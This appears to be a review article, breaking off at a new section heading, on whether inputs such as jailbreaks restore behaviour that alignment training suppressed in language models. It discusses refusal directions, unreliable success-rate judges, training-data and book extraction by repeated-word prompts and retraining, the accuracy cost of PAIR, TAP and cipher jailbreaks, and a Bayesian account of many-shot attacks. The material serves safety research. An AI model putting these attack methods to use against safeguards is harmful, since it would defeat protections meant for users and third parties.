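# Whether inputs can restore behaviour that alignment training suppressed in language models

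## Base models, alignment training and the claim that inputs can undo it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Companies train the models behind today's chatbots in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word across a vast body of general text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Its output can include insults and instructions for crimes. The second stage, alignment training, is much shorter. It uses examples and ratings to turn the base model into an aligned model, an assistant that answers questions helpfully but refuses some.

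Users and researchers keep finding jailbreaks, inputs that make an aligned model do what its developers trained it to refuse. A popular explanation is that alignment training only suppresses the base model's behaviour, and a jailbreak restores it. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) write in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, mostly suppresses unwanted capabilities rather than removing them. They cite earlier work that likened fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around a stable set of abilities. A working jailbreak does not prove that the base model's behaviour has been restored, because the aligned model might have put the harmful answer together from general knowledge in a way the base model never would have.

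### From base model to assistant

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that define the network, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. This procedure does not specifically train the model to answer questions.

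Suppose someone asks a base model and an aligned model how to make a bomb. The base model treats the question as the first line of a document and may continue it with a list of similar questions, a forum reply scolding the asker, or actual instructions. The result may differ on a second try. The aligned model typically gives a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", the example in OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Base models also stray from harmless requests. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) asked the base model Olmo-3-7B how to kill a Python process (a running program) and supplied the first word of the reply. One of the continuations restated the question in the asker's voice.

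Alignment training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests paired with good answers, refusals among them, and train on these with the same next-token objective as before. Preference optimisation follows. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and a second network learns to predict their choices as a numerical reward. The developers then train the language model to maximise

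E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward for answer y to request x, π is the model in training, π_ref is the model as it stood before this stage, and β sets the price of moving away from it. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward network. For each preferred answer y₊ and rejected answer y₋, it raises

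log [π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)] − log [π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x)]

so that the preferred answer gains probability, relative to the reference model, faster than the rejected one. Both methods tie the new model to the old one on purpose. It would be surprising if much of the base model did not survive, and the open question is whether the refused behaviour is in the part that does.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes the model as learning to recognise harmful intent and then map it to a refusal. OpenAI's researchers call refusal training brittle because it focuses on the intent behind the request rather than the content of an unsafe answer. They propose training on the safety of the answer instead, which allows partial help. Counting refusals no longer measures what alignment training suppressed in models trained that way.

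### Looking inside the network

A language model computes its predictions in a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long vector, called an activation, for every token. Researchers study activations with probes, which are simple classifiers used to try to predict a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from one layer's activations. Often the property varies along a single direction in the space of activations. To test whether a behaviour depends on a direction, researchers ablate it, which means they subtract each activation's component along that direction, and see what the model can no longer do.

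Probes and ablations support different conclusions. A successful probe shows that information is present, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that researchers must think carefully about what they conclude from its presence alone. The title of *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an example, in which a probe can still identify harmful requests in models that have begun to comply with them.

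### Three claims in one

The idea that inputs can undo alignment bundles together three claims, and any of them can hold while the others fail.

The survival claim is that the suppressed behaviour is still in the aligned model and that some input can elicit it. An input would confirm this if it brought back something specific to the base model, such as a passage the base model had memorised, without containing that content. The claim is harder to refute because no search can try every input. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe, so the worst behaviour a search finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model can produce. In practice, a long, strong search would refute the claim if it failed on the aligned model while the base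 model readily showed the behaviour. It would also count against the claim if the same inputs produced the behaviour just as often in models that had never learned it, because the inputs would then work even where there was no suppressed behaviour to restore.

According to the fragility claim, behaviour that alignment training changed breaks more easily than behaviour from pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) gives one argument for this, taken from Ji and colleagues: each dataset influences a model in proportion to its size, and pretraining data vastly outweigh alignment data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable* retrained seven chat models on Alpaca, a harmless set of instructions and answers. Refusal weakened in all 21 runs of a retraining method that uses little compute, and harmful compliance rose by a median of 22 points. Harmless data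 in the style of a narrow task mostly left refusal intact. Such results can confirm the fragility claim only when compared with measurements of other skills under the same retraining. If arithmetic or grammar declined as much as refusal, the claim would be wrong. If late-learned but harmless habits, such as an answer format, declined as much, the explanation would be that alignment training came last, not that it concerned safety.

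The mechanism claim concerns why inputs can restore suppressed behaviour. Possible explanations are that alignment training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, that refusal depends on a single direction in the model's activations, that some inputs move the model away from its assistant persona, and that some requests are too unlike the alignment data for the training to cover. A proposed mechanism is more credible if intervening on it alone restores the behaviour and if it predicts which new inputs will work, and less credible if the same attacks still work after developers fix it.

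Whether a jailbreak restores base-model behaviour is a separate question from how fragile refusals are. A jailbreak could restore that behaviour even if the model's refusals were no more fragile than its grammar. A small change to the input could also stop a model from refusing but make it produce gibberish instead of restoring base behaviour.

The term "fragile region" is common in this debate and adds to the confusion because it has three senses. It can mean a kind of input, such as requests in a rare language; a stretch of the answer, such as its opening words; or a part of the network, such as a few neurons or one direction. Evidence that a model has one kind of fragile region is not evidence that it has another. For example, a model can be vulnerable to requests in Zulu even if no small set of neurons causes the vulnerability.

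### What the attacker can touch

Attacks differ in how much access they need. In order of strength:

1. Text only: the attacker writes the request and reads the answer, as often as desired.
2. Prefill: the attacker also writes the start of the model's own answer, and the model continues from there.
3. Gradients: the attacker has the weights of the target, or of a similar model, and calculates which changes to the text would make a compliant answer more probable.
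4. Edited activations: the attacker changes the model's internal vectors while it runs.
5. Retraining: the attacker changes the weights.

Text prompts, prefills and the outputs of gradient searches are all inputs to the model. Editing activations or retraining the model changes its computation, and it may be impossible to restore the same behaviour with text. Results from these two methods are therefore indirect evidence for the claim that inputs can restore suppressed behaviour.

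How well retraining a model indicates what inputs can recover depends on the setting. Che and colleagues tested five input attacks and six tampering attacks on 65 models that had been through "unlearning", training meant to erase dangerous biological knowledge. The better of two tampering attacks that retrain the model did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of them, which makes retraining a good cautious estimate of what inputs might recover. They also tested nine refusal-trained models, which are more relevant here. Retraining again tended to beat inputs, but they found no clear correlation between success at tampering and success with inputs, though nine models are too few to say much. Tampering results did track one proprietary multi-turn attack well.

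### How an attack counts as a success

Most of the evidence arrives as an attack success rate. An evaluator takes a set of harmful requests, applies the attack to each, and passes the answers to a judge, usually another program, that marks success or failure. The rate is the share of requests on which the attack worked, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, stress that this is not the share of attempts. If each independent attempt works with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

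1 − (1 − p)^K

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds is 98%. The number 392 comes from a real comparison, in which a new method scored 89% with 392 answers per request and its rival scored 31% with one. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 plain requests, without a jailbreak, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success, close to the 88% reported elsewhere for the best of 17 jailbreaks. They judged many of the requests barely harmful, so the 83% doesn't measure danger, but it is a baseline that a jailbreak has to beat.

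An attack's measured success also depends on the judge, the method used to decide whether it worked. The crudest judges look for stock refusal phrases and count every other answer as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used this method to score attacks that translate the request into a rare language, and the result was 96.0%. A stricter judge, a language model that gives refusals zero and grades other answers on how specific and convincing they are, scored the same attacks at 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues also checked 50 answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

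Better judges still err. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six common ones with human labels. On a set of answers that contained no outright refusals, the judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench was right 85.5% of the time, yet only 64.7% of the answers it marked as successes were successes to the human labellers. Sheshadri and colleagues concede in a footnote that in some cases most of the successes their own judge recorded may be false. The arithmetic explains why this bites hardest on well-defended models. If a judge catches a share TPR of true successes and wrongly passes a share FPR of failures, then a true rate α shows up on average as

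TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

If the true success rate is 5%, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but also counts 10% of failures as successes, the reported rate will be 14%, nearly three times the true rate.

Judges can also miss successes. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight models grade the same 900 answers, and the share marked compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The small models tended to label harmful answers evasive, especially when the answers were written as fiction. On a second set of 900, one of these small models marked no answers compliant but still agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of items, because most of those items were plain refusals. A success rate means very little without a named judge and a stated number of attempts.

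### Base models refuse too

We can only say that an input restored a behaviour if we know what the base model did. An appendix to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) states without qualification that base models do not refuse harmful requests. But it also reports that the direction linked to refusal in chat models already separates harmful from harmless requests in the base versions.

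In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, in a simple dialogue format and counted answers that opened with stock refusal phrases. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests. Phrase counting is a weak method, as the translation example shows, and Kissane and colleagues caution against relying on the exact rates because they shift with small changes to the prompt. Wang and colleagues used a trained classifier as judge and found a similar pattern in Olmo-3-7B, which refused 56.3% of unsafe prompts and 5.5% of safe ones.

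The base models that refuse requests may not be pure base models. Web text gathered after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contains chatbot refusals. Readers of the post by Kissane and colleagues added that developers now filter pretraining data and mix in synthetic text and instruction examples. Some researchers deliberately add refusals to pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) rewrote harmful web pages as dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why.

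LLaMA 1 does not fit this explanation well, because its web data predate ChatGPT and it still refused about half of the harmful requests. A later check in the comments found that Pythia 12B, trained on a known public dataset, refused 13%. Another commenter suggested that assistants in ordinary text often decline harmful instructions, so refusal is a sensible prediction of what an assistant would write next. But LLaMA 1's refusals were different, being short and blunt, and some steered versions claimed ignorance or inability. Ablating the refusal direction nearly eliminated refusal in base Qwen and Gemma but did not work on base LLaMA 1.

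The most likely explanation is that both sides are partly right. Prediction alone produces some crude refusals, and assistant text in the training data produces the fluent, chat-like ones. At least for Olmo, whose training data are open, the data include such text. Wang and colleagues collected 1,800 documents from them with paragraphs that begin with the usual refusal phrases, but this does not show that the documents cause the refusals. Removing such documents and retraining the model would settle whether they do. Wang and colleagues have already used edits of this type to show that training data determine which opening words trigger mathematical reasoning.

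A base model may appear to refuse harmful prompts because it lacks the ability to answer them. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), an untuned model that could barely write Hausa refused all 500 harmful prompts in that language. The judge rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality, and the model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts.

Full restoration would therefore mean returning to the base model's refusal rate. With the averages from Kissane and colleagues, an attack that cut refusals from 90% to 48% would have undone the whole effect of alignment training on that measure, even though the model still refused almost half of the requests. An attack that brought refusals to zero would have gone beyond restoration, because the base model also refused some requests. A base model's behaviour also depends on small details of the prompt, so the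 48% is not fixed. When Wang and colleagues gave Olmo's base model the same opening word and changed only the punctuation and white space around it, harmful answers to unsafe prompts rose from 0.2% to 42.4%.

Researchers need to measure how often an aligned model complies with harmful requests before they attack it. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a released assistant model, complied with roughly 70% of undisguised harmful requests. A jailbreak with a 75% success rate on that model has therefore restored very little suppressed behaviour.

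## Memorised text and lost accuracy: how much of the original behaviour returns

Researchers need a fixed original for comparison to measure how much of a suppressed behaviour an input has restored. Harmful requests rarely provide one, because it takes an expert to judge whether a set of bomb instructions is as good as the model could have written. Memorised text and arithmetic do provide one, because researchers can check whether the model reproduces a passage from pretraining word for word, and a sum has one right answer.

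### Training text from a repeated word

Language models memorise some of their training text, and it is easy to extract from base models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, prompted nine open models with random snippets of Wikipedia. Between 0.16% and 1.44% of the tokens they generated belonged to passages copied from the training data.

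ChatGPT was harder to test because a chat model replies to a scrap of text instead of continuing it, and because OpenAI keeps its training data secret. To get around the secrecy, Nasr and colleagues merged four public training sets into nine terabytes of web text. They counted output as memorised if it contained a run of at least 50 tokens that also appeared verbatim in this text. They had compared the older data with recent news articles and found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations, so they doubled that number to be safe. The method misses a lot of memorised text. They searched Google by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs and found 150 on the web, but the merged data had matched only 70 of the 494.

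With ordinary prompts, only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens generated by the chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo, belonged to runs of memorised text, the lowest rate of any model in the study. The rate was 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that OpenAI had not turned into a conversational one. From these figures alone, one might conclude that alignment training had stopped the chat model from reproducing memorised text.

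Nasr and colleagues then asked the chat model to repeat a single word forever. It repeated the word several hundred times, then began producing unrelated text. Much of this was nonsense, but some was copied word for word from web pages. The share of memorised tokens rose 150-fold, to about 3%. For $200 in fees, they collected more than 10,000 different memorised passages, the longest of them over 4,000 characters. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers and email addresses.

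A follow-up test gives the best evidence that the attack restored suppressed behaviour. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered and prompted the chat model with all but the last 50 tokens of each. It produced the exact ending 3.5% of the time, compared with 75% for the sibling model. The chat model still retained these passages, since it had reproduced them under attack, but a plain request almost never retrieved them. This comes close to confirming the survival claim, because the attack prompt contained none of the passages it recovered.

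The comparison is limited because the sibling is not a base model. OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, and never made the true base model public. All 1,000 passages also came from the attack's output, so the test doesn't measure how many others the chat model had really lost. The attack's 3% is more than three times the sibling's rate, but this is weak evidence of more than full restoration, because the two rates come from different prompts and the two models produced passages at a similar pace when Nasr and colleagues counted only new ones.

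They found the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack did not work at that time on any other commercial model they tried. A sequel, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), describes two new attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other commercial models. The repeated-word attack now works poorly. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) cites a result in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped repeating the word in 44% of 3,750 runs, but only 0.35% of the tokens that followed were verbatim training text. In the paper's own tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash also stopped repeating the word, but OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did not.

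### Why repetition derails a model

In pretraining, developers join many documents with a special marker between them, and the model learns to ignore everything before the marker. Nasr and colleagues guessed that a long repetition might have the same effect, causing the model to start a new document.

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces the effect to particular parts of the network. The explanation involves attention, which lets a model draw on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. Models direct a surprising amount of attention to the first token of any text, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink, and it seems to help models write fluently.

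To create the sink, a model has to identify the first token. The first layer of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, does this indirectly. Its attention components attend to tokens that differ from the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can only attend to itself, which distinguishes it from the others. One or two neurons in an early layer then add very large values to the first token's activation, and later layers attend to it heavily.

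A long run of one word breaks this method, because each copy can attend to almost nothing except other copies. Yona and colleagues prove that as the number of repetitions grows, the model's representation of the last copy converges to its representation of the same word on its own. The model then treats each copy as if it were the first token. This would also explain why only single-token words set off the effect, which Nasr and colleagues had noticed but could not explain. When a two-token word is repeated, each token always has a different one to attend to.

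Some hard tests support the account. Switching off the neurons removed the large values for both the first token and the repeated tokens. A small patch that holds one neuron at its normal value stopped the derailment in the examples shown and changed scores on five standard benchmarks by less than two points. Yona and colleagues also used the account to find new inputs, made of different words, that trigger the same neurons.

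This fault is mostly separate from fragile alignment. The versions of LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 that Yona and colleagues examined also derail, and they are base models with no alignment training to undo. The leak of training text remains unexplained. Yona and colleagues say they do not know how an attention sink causes it, and their main example, from the base model Pythia-12B, is a loose paraphrase of a web page. Nasr and colleagues saw LLaMA 7B derail without emitting any training data. Researchers outside OpenAI could not inspect the model that leaked the most.

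The repeated-word prompt is good evidence that memorised text survives alignment training. It is poor evidence that alignment is more fragile than the rest of the model, because the prompt made the model stop producing conversation altogether, and alignment training, which uses conversations, had probably never covered the kind of text that followed.

### Whole books

Lawsuits over copyright have since prompted researchers to look for longer texts. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover thirteen published books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly. These are their best results for the first Harry Potter novel:

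| Model | Jailbreak needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% |

Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and the extraction failed. They also warn against reading the table as a ranking, since the settings differed between models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it may have memorised more than 4% of the book, because new attempts starting at later chapters recovered other passages.

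Only the results for Claude and GPT-4.1 are about restoring suppressed behaviour, because Gemini and Grok reproduced the book on request and so had hardly any suppression to overcome. None of the four has a public base model, so it is unknown how much memorised text there was to recover.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) could compare recall before alignment, after alignment and after retraining, because Meta has released both the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 405B. They measured how much of a book's wording a model reproduces in runs of five words or more, over 100 attempts per excerpt, a far more generous standard than Ahmed and colleagues used. The base model reproduced 92.0%. Alignment training cut this to between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book. Liu and colleagues then retrained the aligned model to expand plot summaries into prose,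 using only novels by Haruki Murakami, and its recall of other authors' books rose to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

The retraining data did not contain the books that Llama then reproduced, so the text must have survived in its weights. In a parallel test on three commercial models, retraining on machine-written stories had little effect, while retraining on Virginia Woolf's novels, which the models had almost certainly seen in pretraining, worked as well as retraining on Murakami's. But Llama reproduced the books after retraining, so the result is only indirect evidence of what a prompt could make it reproduce.

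### The jailbreak tax

Reciting a book requires little beyond memory, but harmful requests often require reasoning, so a jailbroken model might agree to help and then do the job badly. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this without having to grade answers to harmful requests. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, then jailbroke the models and checked whether their answers were correct.

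The researchers installed the refusal in three ways. The simplest was to tell the model not to answer questions on a certain topic in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. The attacks could not alter that instruction. The second, stronger method was to retrain the model on some 9,000 to 10,000 questions paired with refusals. The third relied on the safety training a model already had. They reworded school mathematics problems to be about bombs or drugs instead of items such as apples and oranges, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them. Strange wording alone can confuse a model, so they also reworded each problem to be about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model solved in that version.

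The tax is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

tax = (accuracy before − accuracy under attack) / accuracy before

The accuracy under attack includes only questions that the model answered, so refusals do not count as mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Nikolić and colleagues measured a tax of 91% for the worst attack on this test. That corresponds to a jailbroken accuracy of 8.5%, since (93.9 − 8.5) / 93.9 is 91%.

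The same percentage can mean different things on different tests. The model originally scored 79.2% on four-option biology questions, where guessing would give 25%. A tax of 68% would therefore reduce it to guessing, meaning that none of the knowledge had returned.

The attacks differed enormously in what they cost Llama 3.1 70B when a system prompt had installed the refusal:

| Attack | What it changes | Accuracy lost |
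|---|---|---|
| Counter-instruction | Adds permission to the system prompt | None |
| Retraining | Trains the model to answer again | Little |
| Many examples | Fills the prompt with answered questions | Little |
| Translation | Puts the question into another language | Over 40% on the hardest competition mathematics |
| TAP | A second model rewrites the request, exploring several versions | Over 40% on the same problems |
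| PAIR | A second model rewrites the request until the target answers | 91% on school mathematics, over 80% on the hardest competition problems |

An attack's success rate did not predict its tax. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP obtained answers to more than 99% of the reworded problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. In an ordinary evaluation, the same result would count as an almost complete defeat of the safety training. Prompts with many examples had a low tax, but they worked less than 20% of the time on the biology questions, so the estimate comes from a minority of questions that may not be typical.

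Nikolić and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B lost about as much accuracy under attack as smaller Llama models, although a more capable model might be expected to cope better with garbled requests. Its baseline accuracy was 95.1% on school mathematics and 82.8% on biology. On the biology questions, the most successful attacks tended to reduce its accuracy slightly more than that of the smaller models. Harder problems did not increase the loss.

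### Distorted questions or missing abilities

A damaged answer may mean that the model has partly lost the ability, or that the attack distorted the question so badly that the model would have answered it poorly anyway. The evidence favours the second explanation.

In the same experiments, the counter-instruction caused no loss of accuracy, so the models could still do the mathematics. This was bound to be true when a system prompt had installed the refusal, because the weights had not changed. The results from models retrained to refuse mathematics are more informative. These models kept their scores on humanities and social science questions, and a second round of retraining restored their ability to do mathematics, although the new questions and answers could have retaught them some of it.

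*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reports a more direct test, which applied jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model that has no refusal training and answers harmful requests. The jailbreaks that were most effective at making aligned models comply tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. The same jailbreaks also tended to worsen GPT-4o's answers to harmless exam questions. Neither model had a suppressed ability to restore in these tests, so the jailbreaks themselves must have made the answers worse.

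In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic took the second approach much further. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which hide the request in a cipher, to five sets of biology and science questions that the models would normally answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible. The difference seems to come from how well the models decoded the ciphers. In the transcripts, a model that decoded the cipher usually got the question right, and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku could not.

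This seems to contradict the finding on Llama 405B, but the two studies used different attacks. Zhu and colleagues disguised each question with a fixed recipe, which a better model can reverse. The heaviest losses in the Llama experiments came from PAIR and TAP, in which another model rewrites the request. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriter to change only the context and leave the question alone, but if it lost details anyway, even a larger model could not recover them and would correctly solve a different problem. Neither study checked whether this happened. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would, which reduces the loss of accuracy.

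Running the same attack on the model before and after it learned to refuse would cleanly separate the two explanations. Any accuracy the earlier version loses is due to distortion from the attack. If the later version loses more, alignment training has removed some of the ability, or at least made it unrecoverable with that attack. Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers access to models without safety training, which would allow this comparison for dangerous skills.

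Until someone tests weapons expertise directly, results from mathematics may overstate how well abilities survive safety training. Models use arithmetic all the time, and no developer would want safety training to damage it. Expertise that is useful only for weapons could survive less well, especially if the developer has tried to erase it.

### Willingness, knowledge and skill

Behaviour can be "restored" in at least three senses. The weakest is willingness, where the model stops refusing. Attack success rates measure this and, if the judge is strict, a little more. A stronger sense is knowledge, where the model again produces particular facts or passages it had withheld. The strongest is full skill, where the model works through a problem as well as it did before alignment training.

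Jailbreaks can reduce a model's accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. Under the 28 jailbreaks, Opus 4.6 answered 87.8% of a set of fact-heavy biology questions correctly, compared with 89.9% without them. Its score on puzzles about planning DNA cloning experiments fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that decoding a jailbreak competes with the reasoning a problem requires, but they call the pattern suggestive because they had only five sets of questions. The cloning puzzles are also very long, and a typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to them, so length may explain the drop.

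Longer tasks might widen the gap. In a preliminary trial, Zhu and colleagues tested a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training on biology research tasks that involved searching the web and delegating work to copies of itself. Nine jailbreaks cut its score by 40% on average, even though this version would attempt the tasks without a jailbreak. Part of that loss came from requiring the model to work in cipher throughout, which it did only some of the time.

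A model can regain its full skill when an attack leaves the question readable. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy on the question sets under Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for text to put in front of a request. However, this attack targets the separate filter that screens conversations for Anthropic, not the model's own refusals. The nearest equivalent for refusals in these experiments is a prompt filled with examples of answered questions, and Llama lost little accuracy when that prompt worked.

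The original behaviour differs between the two measurements. For memorised books, it is the base model's recall. For the jailbreak tax, it is the performance of the model just before Nikolić and colleagues made it refuse, and in Claude's case that model was already a finished assistant. A tax of zero therefore means that the assistant's competence has returned, not that the model behaves like a base model again.

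## Prompts filled with many examples of the unwanted behaviour

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt while their weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. For example, after seeing a few English words paired with their French translations, a model will translate the next English word. An attacker can exploit this by filling a prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful requests and putting a new request at the end. A mathematical theory offers a reason why such prompts should restore suppressed behaviour, and it is precise enough to test experimentally.

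### The aligned model as a mixture

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a probability distribution over texts and split it in two:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved part and P₊ a well-behaved one. The weight α is the share of the ill-behaved part before the model has read any prompt. The parts could correspond to different sources of training text, or to personas the model can take on. Alignment training makes α small. (Here α and β have nothing to do with the same letters in earlier formulas.)

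A prompt changes the weights. Once the model has read a text s, Bayes' rule gives the odds of the ill-behaved part as

[α / (1 − α)] · [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

Text that is far more probable under P₋ than under P₊ therefore raises the odds. Suppose each sentence typical of P₋ raises the logarithm of the odds by β on average. The two parts then carry equal weight after

ln((1 − α)/α) / β

sentences. With β = 0.5 and α at one in a million, that takes 28 sentences. With α at one in a billion, it takes 42. Alignment training that made the ill-behaved part a thousand times rarer would cost the attacker only 14 more sentences, and another 14 would make that part about a thousand times as likely as the well-behaved one.

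The theorem scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). If P₋ averages some negative score γ or lower after every possible prompt, then a prompt exists that pulls the whole model's average below γ + ε. Its length in sentences is

(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

This is an upper limit on how much text the attacker needs, so shorter prompts may work too.

The same calculation gives the extra text an attacker needs to overcome several defences. If a developer generates n answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs ln(n)/β more sentences, or about nine for n = 100 and β = 0.5. If the conversation starts with a safety instruction, the attacker needs extra text roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. The model's refusals count as evidence for P₊, so an attacker who works up to the request over several turns needs more text in total than one who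 puts everything into the first message.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so they retrained a copy to be disagreeable and prompted the original with the copy's sentences. The original's predictions moved towards the copy's, and they estimated from a fit to the curve that the crossover came at three sentences. The original began to misbehave at about that length. A standard safety instruction delayed this by about one sentence. Their estimates of β for models in the LLaMA family ranged from 5 to 20, far above the 0.5 in the example. The retrained copy probably differed from the original in style as well as in agreeableness, and every such difference raises the estimate of β.

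The base model's β was a fifth of the aligned model's. Wolf and colleagues suggest that alignment training may make bad behaviour rarer (lower α) but also easier to single out (higher β). In an invented example, if training cut α from one in a thousand to one in a billion but raised β from 0.1 to 0.5, the number of sentences needed would fall from 70 to 42, making the attack easier. Wolf and colleagues leave the idea as a conjecture, and it relies on the same retrained copies.

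### What the theorem assumes

If α were exactly zero, no amount of evidence could raise the odds. A standard language model gives every token some positive probability, so any harmful text has a nonzero probability. But the theorem also requires a part of the model that keeps misbehaving after every prompt, including prompts that ask it to stop. Training might remove any such part and still leave every individual sentence possible.

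Real models also have limited context windows, which protect them only when β is very small. With β = 0.01 and α at one in a billion, the attacker needs 2,073 sentences. These would not fit into Llama 2's 4,096-token window, but they fit easily into the longest windows now available.

A more serious problem is that the basic theorem requires β to hold throughout the prompt, so the thousandth sentence must add evidence at the same minimum rate as the first. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues relax this requirement to let the evidence per sentence shrink as a power of the prompt's length. Such a relaxation has a limit, because if the evidence from the nth sentence shrinks faster than 1/n by a fixed power of n, the total stays bounded, and a model with a small enough α would be safe from this kind of prompt at any length.

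Another question is whether a transformer, the type of network behind these models, is such a mixture. In a trivial sense it is, because any probability distribution can be written as a weighted sum of two others. The formula is a substantive claim only if the two parts stay distinguishable on the text the attacker supplies. Developers could train a model on conversations in which a user pastes in a hundred harmful exchanges and the assistant then refuses. The pasted text would then become probable under P₊ too, so it would no longer favour P₋, and β for that kind of prompt would drop towards zero. The theorem might still apply to other kinds of prompts.

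Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. They divide a request into a harmful topic and the wording around it, and let the attacker change only the wording. Suppose the model has n possible answers and a new wording can shift its probabilities over them by up to a distance d. The attacker's chance of finding a working prompt is then at least

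1 − c · (1 − Φ(a + d√(n − 1)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and a rises with the number of harmful answers among the n. The factor c measures how tightly training has packed the model into the region the attacker cannot reach. For a very well-aligned model, c can be so large that the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing.

The proof also assumes much of the claim that suppressed behaviour survives training, because Su and colleagues take it as given that harmful answers remain possible after alignment training. They attribute this to the KL penalty, which keeps the new model close to its predecessor and so preserves its ability to write whatever the predecessor could. To weaken this effect, they changed the penalty's comparison for harmful requests by giving the predecessor the request with a safety reminder in front. The average attack success rate on the HarmBench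 benchmark fell from 42.0% to 37.0%. This drop is modest, so the penalty probably accounts for only a small part of the problem, or the reminder weakened its effect only a little.

### From five examples to 256

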